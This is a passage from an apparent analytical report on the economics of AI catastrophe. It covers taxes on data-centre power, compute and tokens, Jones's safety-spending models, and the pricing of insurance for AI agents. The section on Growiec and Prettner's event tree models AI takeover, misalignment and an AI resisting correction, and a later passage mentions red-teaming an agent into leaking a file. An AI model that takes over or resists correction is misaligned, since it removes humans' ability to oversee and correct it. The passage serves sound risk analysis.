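where k sets the scale and b measures how steeply the loss rises. If z varies at random, the chance of a loss above y is the chance that z exceeds (y/k)^(1/b).

As long as the system stays below the threshold, every recorded loss is zero, however close it has come, so the average of past losses is also zero.

Whether the losses beyond the threshold have a heavy tail depends on the distribution of z. If z has a Pareto tail with index a, the loss has a Pareto tail with index a/b. With a = 3, losses that rise in proportion to z have an index of 3, and so a finite mean and variance. Losses that rise with the square of z have an index of 1.5, and those that rise with the cube have an index of 1 and an infinite mean. But if z follows a normal distribution, the tail thins faster than any Pareto tail, whatever the value of b. Perrier acknowledges that the tail may fall off exponentially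 or as a power, depending on the distribution.

In the paper's worked example, the state of the system changes with the square root of z. If the loss is the square of the state, it rises in proportion to z, with no jump at the threshold, so the steep response does not make the tail heavier. Perrier also considers systems whose losses grow without limit as they approach the threshold from above. These produce heavy tails under almost any distribution, but they imply that a system barely past the threshold does more damage than one far past it, which is hard to believe of AI.

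Perrier calls this a toy model, and it contains no data. Nobody has identified the number that would correspond to z for a real AI system, and an insurer would need to know that number's distribution.

#### Average scores and worst-case scores

There are data on how badly language models behave in their worst replies. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave eleven language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the four scores for each reply into

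L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

where each h is one of the scores. The logarithms stretch the top of the scale, so a score of 0.99 counts for much more than one of 0.9. They then compared each model's average L with its average over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. The right-hand column below follows from the other two.

| Model | Average score | Average over the worst 5% | Share of total score from the worst 5% |
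|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

On the test run by Abhishek and colleagues, a model's average score was a good guide to its worst-case score. The two scores rank all eleven models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their table of results does not support this. They single out these two models, which differ by only 8% in the worst cases.

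The right-hand column shows that the lower a model's average score, the more of it tends to come from a few very bad replies. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total comes from 45 prompts, compared with a fifth for the worst model. If AI developers remove common failures faster than rare ones, the incident rate will fall while the remaining risk becomes more concentrated in the tail. Trout and colleagues suspect this pattern in the incident data.

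These results can't be converted into money. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as tools for comparison, not probabilities of real harm. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the worst 5% of results don't represent the worst 5% in ordinary use. Two of the three scoring models were also among the eleven tested, and a model that refuses to answer can score well. Above all, the test measures one reply at a time and caps each score, whereas a catastrophic loss would come from an action with consequences outside the conversation.

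### Taxing electricity, computing or tokens

Legislators are acting before better data are available. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They give three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harm, to compensate the people who bear it, and to pay for oversight. Only discouraging harm requires the tax to match the harm.

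A tax equal to the damage from data centres' pollution is feasible. Muller's figures imply about $100 of damage per megawatt-hour, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average commercial electricity price of about 13 cents. But a uniform national tax would overcharge data centres in some states and undercharge them in others. Among the ten states where data centres do the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa, which burns more coal and gas. Taxing emissions directly would avoid this problem and would treat a data centre like any other user of dirty electricity.

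Other proposals would tax AI itself. A *compute tax* falls on computing power, either on the chips and buildings or on the calculations they perform. A *token tax* falls on use, measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Providers already bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study a version in which a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would send 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. They want to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers, and do not try to price catastrophe.

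#### The extra risk from one more unit

Could such a tax also cover the risk of catastrophe? Its rate would have to equal the extra expected harm from one more unit of use:

tax = S × (increase in the probability of disaster per extra unit)

where S is the cost of the disaster. Suppose S is $1 trillion and the chance this year is 1 in 1,000, so that the expected loss is $1 billion. Spread over the 38 billion kilowatt-hours that Muller attributes to AI, it comes to 2.6 cents each. But, as with the imaginary AI service, the average need not be the right tax.

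| How the chance of disaster depends on AI use | Right tax per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to use | 2.6 cents |
| It rises with the square of use | 5.3 cents |
| It rises with the cube of use | 7.9 cents |
| It depends only on whether someone builds a certain model | Nothing on everyday use |
| It falls with use, because defenders gain more than attackers | Less than nothing, meaning a subsidy |

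The expected loss is $1 billion in every row, so even a perfect estimate of the total risk would not be enough to set the tax. The total would instead help determine how much society should pay to avoid the disaster altogether.

Where the extra unit is used also matters. ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that an American tax would move data centres to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. If so, a tax that cut data-centre electricity use in Virginia by a kilowatt-hour would reduce global risk by much less than the risk from that kilowatt-hour.

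### A tax or a limit

A government that can't set the right tax could limit the quantity of computing instead. Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, worked out in 1974 when each is better for a regulator who doesn't know exactly how much the activity is worth to firms. A tax fixes the price but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

Suppose the value to firms of one more unit of computing falls by m dollars with each unit they already use, and the harm from one more unit rises by h dollars. The regulator sets a tax or a limit that would be ideal on average. Computing then turns out to be worth s dollars a unit more than expected. Under a tax, firms use s/m more units. Under a limit, they use no more. The ideal increase lies in between, at s/(m + h). Averaged over all possible surprises, the advantage of the tax over the limit is

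σ²(m − h) / (2m²)

where σ² is the variance of s. A tax is better if m exceeds h, and a limit is better if h exceeds m. The table shows the three cases for m = $1 and a surprise of $10.

| Rise in harm per extra unit (h) | Ideal increase in use | Increase under a tax | Increase under a limit | Cost of the tax's error | Cost of the limit's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 8 units | 10 units | none | $2.50 | $40 |
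| $1 | 5 units | 10 units | none | $25 | $25 |
| $4 | 2 units | 10 units | none | $160 | $10 |

When harm rises gently, a tax does little damage by letting firms expand. When harm rises steeply, the same expansion is very expensive.

A tax suits data-centre pollution because each extra kilowatt-hour does about as much harm as the one before. A limit may suit catastrophic risk better, particularly if Perrier is right about thresholds, but that depends on how well the regulator knows where the threshold lies. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster happens when computing passes some level between 100 and 200 units, and every level in that range is equally likely. Each extra unit in the range then adds a 1% chance of disaster, or $10 billion of expected harm. Because that amount is the same for every unit, a tax works well. If engineers could narrow the range to between 148 and 152 units, each unit inside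 it would add $250 billion of expected harm and units below it would add none. A limit at 148 would then be much safer than a tax, which might let firms overshoot before officials could raise it.

If uncertainty about the size of the disaster is unrelated to errors in estimating what computing is worth to firms, it makes the tax and the limit wrong by the same amount, so it does not favour either.

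*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the rule to several governments whose pollution affects one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government's best choice still follows the original formula, applied to its own costs and benefits. For AI, this suggests that a country that counts only its own people's share of the harm from a global disaster may choose a tax where a worldwide regulator would choose a limit, because the country's harm curve is flatter than the world's.

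### Computing has benefits and is a poor measure of danger

The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), accepts that a corrective tax should equal the external harm, but points out that computing may have external benefits too. Chip makers learn by producing, and some of what they learn makes later chips cheaper for everyone. New uses of a general technology also give other firms ideas they don't pay for. If these benefits outweigh the harm, the right tax is negative. Albrecht distrusts claims about both external harms and external benefits, because people can assert whichever suits their argument. Most of the productivity gains in ITIF's case against the tax are not external benefits, because customers pay for them, which makes them part of what computing is already worth to firms.

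Albrecht also cites the standard result that governments should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, because the tax distorts production all along the supply chain. That result concerns taxes meant to raise revenue, so it is a strong objection to funding social programmes with a compute tax but a much weaker objection to taxing harm that the computing itself causes.

The weakest point of the idea is the link between computing and danger. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing in a model's training as a rough sign of capability and risk, as did an executive order by President Biden that his successor revoked. Irwin and colleagues note that if a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, a tax on calculations falls by half. For a dangerous model, the tax would fall just as its harmful output became easier to produce.

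Tokens are a steadier measure of output but no better as a measure of danger. The tax would be the same on a thousand tokens translating a menu as on a thousand tokens of code for attacking a power grid. As in Shavell's analysis of taxes on uncertain harm, a uniform rate leads safe users to do too little and dangerous users to do too much. The token tax would also exempt sales between businesses, so it would miss many of the AI agents that firms use internally. Irwin and colleagues call it a core enforcement problem that the tax would be hard to collect from anyone who runs a freely available model on private machines, which a person planning an attack has an obvious reason to do.

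A tax meant to pay for oversight avoids most of these difficulties, because lawmakers can base its rate on the inspectors' budget without estimating the probability of a disaster. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, whereas most other regulation needs enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

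## Economic models of AI catastrophe: how much to pay to avoid it

The $1 trillion disaster in the tax examples was hypothetical. Several economists instead put a price on the worst case, in which AI kills everyone. Some then ask how much a country should pay to make it less likely, while others ask how much of the risk to accept in return for faster growth.

### The value of a statistical life

The *value of a statistical life* is the total amount a group of people will pay for a safety measure that prevents one death on average. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. US agencies use about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules, and Muller used the same figure for deaths from data-centre pollution. The figure describes how people trade money against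 small risks, so it does not mean that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applied a value of $10 million per life to the risk from AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

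The sum counts only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments do not need to appeal to future generations to justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They object that such appeals would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

### Jones's model of safety spending

The $100,000 would be the right price only for spending that removed the whole risk. Jones's model adds the question of how much risk the money removes. It covers one period, ten years in the baseline, which ends with a single danger that kills everyone or no one. People have income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest. They choose x to make this as large as possible:

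u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

Here u is the utility of consumption during the period, V is the utility of the rest of their lives if they survive, β discounts the future, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. Jones assumes that money lowers this chance with diminishing returns. His formula is equivalent to

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^n

where δ₀ is the chance if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, n is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one year's GDP eliminates. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending a full year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount cuts it below 0.5%.

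A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption. Ten years from now, after ageing and discounting, that value falls to about 120 years. With these values, Jones finds the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
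| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation of equal size | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Let W be what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline it is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6. If T is the length of the period in years, Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

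ξ × T × W < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. It would not be if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk as in the baseline, or if the starting risk were 0.1%.

Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with random ones. He drew the starting risk evenly from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, ξ from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years.

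| Simulation | Average best spending, share of GDP a year | Draws in which zero is best | Draws in which at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Also values one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Starting risk from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the main version, fewer than 2% of draws fall between zero and 1% of GDP. The model tends to recommend either a very large programme or none.

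### Checking the answer in dollars

In dollar terms, the baseline level of spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000, or about 6% of income over the decade.

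The problem is the T in the condition above. Jones multiplies the benefit by ten because the spending lasts ten years, but his model counts only one year of the cost, which also lasts ten years. With the full cost included, the condition for spending nothing becomes ξ × W < 1. In the baseline, ξ × W is 0.3, so a year's income buys safety worth 0.3 years' income. Even the first dollar, which buys the most safety, buys only about 40 cents' worth, so the best spending in the baseline is zero.

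In a rough recalculation with Jones's own ranges, the best amount to spend is zero in about 85% of draws, and the average falls from 8% of GDP to about 0.5%. Jones's August 2025 slides and a Stanford article by Gilson (2026) contain the original figures. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

Neither average can be used directly as a budget, because the planner in each simulated draw knows how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing either.

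The case for spending more than the world does now is much stronger than the case for spending 8%. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an extra $1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline curve gives a reduction about 40% of that size, but on that curve the first billion is barely more effective than the hundredth. If the most useful research comes first, the first billion could easily do two or three times better than the curve implies.

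In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones suggests a more modest minimum of a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, and calls it easy to justify. To be worth its cost, one year of that spending would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000, which is 0.3% of a 1% risk. A reduction of that size is plausible, but nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk.

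### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The spending model takes AI's arrival for granted. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered whether to use the technology at all. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

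The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the left side rises and they eventually stop.

How soon they stop depends on their risk aversion, which also drives Weitzman's dismal theorem. With a risk aversion of 1, which makes utility the logarithm of consumption, the left side rises so slowly that people run AI for 40 years. They accept a 33% chance of extinction and end up 55 times richer if they survive. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With 3, they stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, and they should not start at all at any of these levels of risk aversion.

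Jones's second version has a single risk at the start, and he calculates the largest one worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

His later slides summarize the results for 2 and 3 as "2% or less", which fits only the bottom row. At either value, utility has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already close enough to it that even infinite wealth adds little. People will accept more risk for longer life because they can trade one chance of dying against another. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people will accept more than a 1-in-4 chance of extinction for that.

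Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the largest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 3, discounting the future very little lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves them, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

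The loss from extinction is finite in all these calculations because Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so the infinite expected loss of the dismal theorem cannot arise. But the acceptable risk still ranges from below 1% to above 90%, and none of that variation comes from evidence about AI.

### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model that choice for a new technology that can spread through the economy while society learns whether it is dangerous. Jones summarizes their result as showing that delay can be best when the costs are irreversible. When damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more productive technology also does more harm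 if it goes wrong.

A stripped-down example, simpler than their model, shows how proportional damage creates a threshold. Suppose the old technology produces A a year and the new one produces B. A disaster would cost D years of the new technology's output, and its chance each year is q. Adoption pays if

B − A > q × D × B, which is the same as 1 − A/B > q × D

The left side approaches 1 as the new technology improves but never reaches it, so if q × D is 1 or more, no gain in productivity is enough.

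Suppose that there is a 50% chance the technology is dangerous, that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that D is 30. A disaster during a small-scale trial would reveal the danger without doing much damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

| Quiet years in the trial | Chance that the technology is dangerous | q × D | How productive it must be to justify adoption |
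|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 | No level is enough |
| 10 | 26% | 0.78 | 4.5 times the old technology |
| 20 | 11% | 0.33 | 1.5 times the old technology |

Such a trial works only if the technology's danger is visible on a small scale. A system that becomes dangerous only above some size, as in Perrier's threshold model, would pass the trial and could still cause harm later.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a related criticism of Jones's spending model in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). He observed that people in the model decide once, whereas in reality adoption and information about the danger develop together. He also doubted that a government can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

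### A tree of takeover scenarios

Jones treats extinction as a single event. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into steps, much as nuclear engineers do with an event tree. They begin with *transformative AI*, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and ask four questions:

1. Does it arrive? Call the probability p₁.
2. Does it take over, so that it makes the important decisions and people can't take them back? (p₂)
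3. Is it misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing? (p₃)
4. If its goals are good at first, does it resist correction when they later prove mistaken? (p₄)

The probability of doom, which includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With invented values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 20%, misalignment contributes 8 percentage points of risk and later failure contributes 6.4. A model of only AI whose goals are bad from the start would leave out almost half the risk.

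Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly:

- The AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for something else.
- Its goal omits something people need, such as fresh water.
- Its goal includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has side effects, such as pollution, that gradually raise the danger.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

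One analysis assumes that the economy grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 5% to 40% with one, and calculates the risk at which the two futures are equally good. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and logarithmic utility, people should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If logarithmic utility is replaced by a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 100,000.

Jones's limit for a risk aversion of 2 was 4.9%, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the gap comes from how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their formula counts it in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The number looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would make $1 a year enough to live on. With a risk aversion of 2, it also makes a year of life worth about 47,000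 years of consumption, while Jones uses 6.

| Consumption today, as a multiple of survival needs | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (matches Jones's value of life) | 6 | 7.8% |
| 50 | 49 | 1.1% |
| 47,000 (implied by their results) | 47,000 | 0.001% |

Another of their results cannot be right. With a risk aversion of 2, they find that a 30% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 30% chance of later extinction is acceptable if the later risk is at least 1,785 years away. But a 30% immediate risk is far above their own limit of 1 in 100,000, so no delay in the later risk could make the combination acceptable.

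The logarithmic results are more believable, because they imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. In that version, Growiec and Prettner find that people would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds in the economy they use for comparison, which grows by 30% a year, because it would set consumption back only about seven years. The setback would be much longer for people whose incomes grow at 2%.

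### Probabilities chosen by hand

Each of these models includes extinction as an explicit scenario. This avoids the problem with short loss records, where ten years without a disaster produce an average that leaves disasters out. But the economist has to choose the probability. Jones's range of 0 to 2% is low compared with surveys of AI researchers, yet no record supports it, and raising the top of the range to 10% more than doubles the average spending in his model. Growiec and Prettner's tree needs four probabilities that no record supports. Nuclear engineers could use counts of broken pumps and stuck valves, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate how often one would go well.

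*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work such as Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. If there were only a 50% chance that it would, the risk would halve, and so would the value of removing it.

Lashkari raised the possibility of choosing the policy that does best under the worst probability in a plausible range, which is one way to act under Knightian uncertainty. With Jones's range, this means acting as if the risk were 2%, so the answer depends entirely on the upper limit chosen.

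In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to live to enjoy their savings. A constant 1% yearly chance of extinction works like an extra percentage point on the discount rate. A greater threat therefore gives people less reason to invest in removing it, which the paper offers as one explanation for low spending on preventing catastrophes.

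### Losses between ordinary incidents and extinction

In Jones's spending model, either everyone dies or nobody does. The model leaves out disasters that kill only some people. It also leaves out the nonfatal catastrophes Lashkari asked about, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of economic and political power.

Suppose an AI-assisted attack killed 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $34 trillion, more than a year's GDP. A 5% chance of such an attack over the decade adds $1.7 trillion to the expected loss, while a 1% chance that everyone in the country dies adds $34 trillion. Extinction dominates the total unless the smaller disaster is very likely.

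Insurers and courts, however, need a price for the smaller disaster, because nobody could make a claim after extinction. An attack that killed 1% of the population would leave millions of grieving families and many insolvent firms, and none of these models helps an insurer to price it.

Jones's calculations also treat a 1% chance of extinction and the certain death of 1% of the population as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the deaths would accept less extinction risk than his tables imply is acceptable.

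### Does $10 million a life hold for large risks?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the small sums people pay to avoid small risks of death. Most people can't pay in proportion to avoid large risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would cost $1 million per person, which most people do not have.

Jones's baseline values show where the simple multiplication stops being accurate. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, people pay over ten years, and their risk aversion is 2, they would give up a share of consumption equal to 12q/(1 + 12q) to remove a risk q. The formula has the same form as Weitzman's for climate catastrophe.

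| Risk removed | Share of consumption by simple multiplication | Share people would actually give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 12% | 11% |
| 5% | 60% | 38% |
| 10% | 120% | 55% |

On these assumptions, the $10 million figure is therefore a reasonable guide for a 1% risk, but it overstates what people could pay to avoid the larger risks that some AI researchers estimate.

The price of extinction also depends on whose lives count and at what value. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) and a $600 trillion estimate by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at only $50,000. Eight billion lives at $10 million each would be worth $80,000 trillion, almost 150 times the playbook's figure.

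### Chevalier's comment: what governments pay to stop asteroids

In a comment on Jones's chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025, *Existential AI risk*) checked the $10 million against what governments actually spend. She agreed that society should invest much more in reducing the danger from AI, but pointed out that Covid spending and ordinary safety rules don't concern extinction. They also mainly protect the people who pay for them, while one country's spending on AI safety would protect everyone.

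Asteroid defence is a closer comparison. Chevalier put the chance of an asteroid strike that would destroy the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million a year. She guessed that American efforts, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path, had halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the chance by 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans and a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the implied value of a life is

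$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million

or a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies for people ten years older.

Her estimate is rough. About two fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, and she counts such a strike as if it killed every American. Leaving these out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. Counting lives saved abroad lowers it. If all 8 billion people in the world are included, the value is about $50,000, the same as Posner's.

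Low spending does not prove that people place a low value on their lives. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it. Chevalier suggests that voters may be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against a very unlikely event. The problem would be worse for AI, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while the probability of an AI disaster is a matter of opinion.

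Countries also have a reason to let others pay. For example, the United States and Europe do nearly all the world's asteroid defence. Chevalier thinks free-riding could be worse for AI, because AI also brings large immediate profits. If rich countries slowed their own development, others might speed up, which would undo some of the reduction in risk.

Jones repeats the $10 million argument in his February 2026 slides without answering the asteroid comparison. He does raise the problem of competition, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax could pay for research in one country, but it would not make other countries contribute.

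## Insurance for AI agents: premiums, shared failures and exclusions

Models of extinction don't help insurers price policies now. Several insurers already sell cover for *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks, such as moving money or changing software, with little human supervision. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues published a formula for the premium. It includes a term for accumulation, but they don't give its value or a method for finding it.

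### The formula, term by term

The formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a bank's customer-service agent completes a million tasks a year and makes a costly mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and each mistake costs the bank $20,000. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Term | Value | Running total |
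|---|---|---|
| Severity × probability × exposure | $20,000 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| System, for good safeguards | × 0.8 | $160,000 |
| Sector, for banking | × 1.5 | $240,000 |
| Accumulation | × 1.25 | $300,000 |
| Profit margin of 10% | ÷ 0.9 | $333,000 |

*Severity* is the average cost of an incident. CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an Air Canada chatbot's invented refund policy, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's settlement of a copyright lawsuit. An average of such different events would be useless, so an insurer has to price each kind of failure separately. Trout and colleagues suggest starting from what the same mistake costs when a person makes it. For example, a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. They also suggest *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find out how much damage it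 can do. They say this bounds the worst case, but the bound is weak, because testers who get an agent to leak a file cannot show that it will never do anything worse.

*Probability* is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Where there are no claims records, Trout and colleagues would estimate it by running the agent on simulated everyday tasks. Unlike an industry average, this measures the current version of the customer's own system. It works well for common mistakes, but if an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will find no failure about nine times out of ten.

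*Exposure* is how much a customer uses AI. Insurers usually estimate it from the customer's revenue or number of employees, but two banks of the same size may use AI very differently. Trout and colleagues would rather get usage figures from the model's provider, much as some car insurers collect data on driving.

The *system* term adjusts the price for the agent's design, including whether it deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends, and how well its safeguards work. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. The system term may count safeguards twice, because a test of the finished agent already reflects their effect on its mistakes.

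The *sector* term reflects the consequences of a mistake, since an error in a bank can bring fines and market losses that an error in a stockroom would not. Dividing by one minus the profit margin works like dividing by 0.85 in Walters and Morin's hurricane premium, but makes no allowance for commissions and other expenses.

Trout and colleagues say the *accumulation* term, which covers shared failures, is the most uncertain. They think this risk is low for now, or that insurers can manage it by excluding it from their policies.

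### Why catastrophe should not be a multiplier

The accumulation term adds $60,000 to the bank's premium before the profit margin. If the bank improves its agent so that ordinary mistakes halve, every later figure in the table halves too. That includes the charge for accumulation, even though the bank still relies on the same underlying model, which is no less likely to fail for all its users at once.

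| How the insurer charges for accumulation | Premium before | Premium after ordinary mistakes halve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 1.25 | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| Adds $60,000 | $333,000 | $200,000 |

The insurer could correct the multiplier by raising it to 1.5, but it would have to raise it again each time a customer's ordinary mistakes became rarer. By Trout and colleagues' own index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. An insurer that applied the formula with a fixed multiplier would have cut its catastrophe charge per unit of use by the same proportion.

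It is reasonable to multiply both parts of the premium by the amount of use, because a bank that uses its agent twice as much will probably lose about twice as much if the model fails. The added charge could be the amount of use, times the loss per unit of use in a shared failure, times the probability of that failure. This calculation would leave out only the rate of ordinary mistakes.

An added term for extreme losses does not solve the problem if the insurer works it out one policy at a time. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this premium:

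P = (1 + θ) × E(L) + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

Here E(L) is the expected loss, CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and the insurer chooses θ and λ. For a policy with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the expected loss is $10,000 and the worst 5% of outcomes average $200,000. For any single claim with a probability below 5%, CVaR₉₅(L) is exactly 20 times the expected loss, so it acts as a multiplier. CVaR₉₅(L) is also the same whether or not other customers' claims arrive in the same year. Xu and colleagues recognize this and say that failures of a shared model need a separate layer of cover.

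### Ten thousand policies and one shared failure

The cost of that layer depends mostly on capital. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed about $127 million only once in 250 years.

Now suppose the customers rely on a few AI models, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that one model fails and causes a claim on half of the policies. This adds 0.25 percentage points to each policy's annual chance of a claim. If the chance of an ordinary claim falls to 0.75%, the total stays at 1% and expected claims stay at $100 million, but the 1-in-250-year loss rises to about $5 billion.

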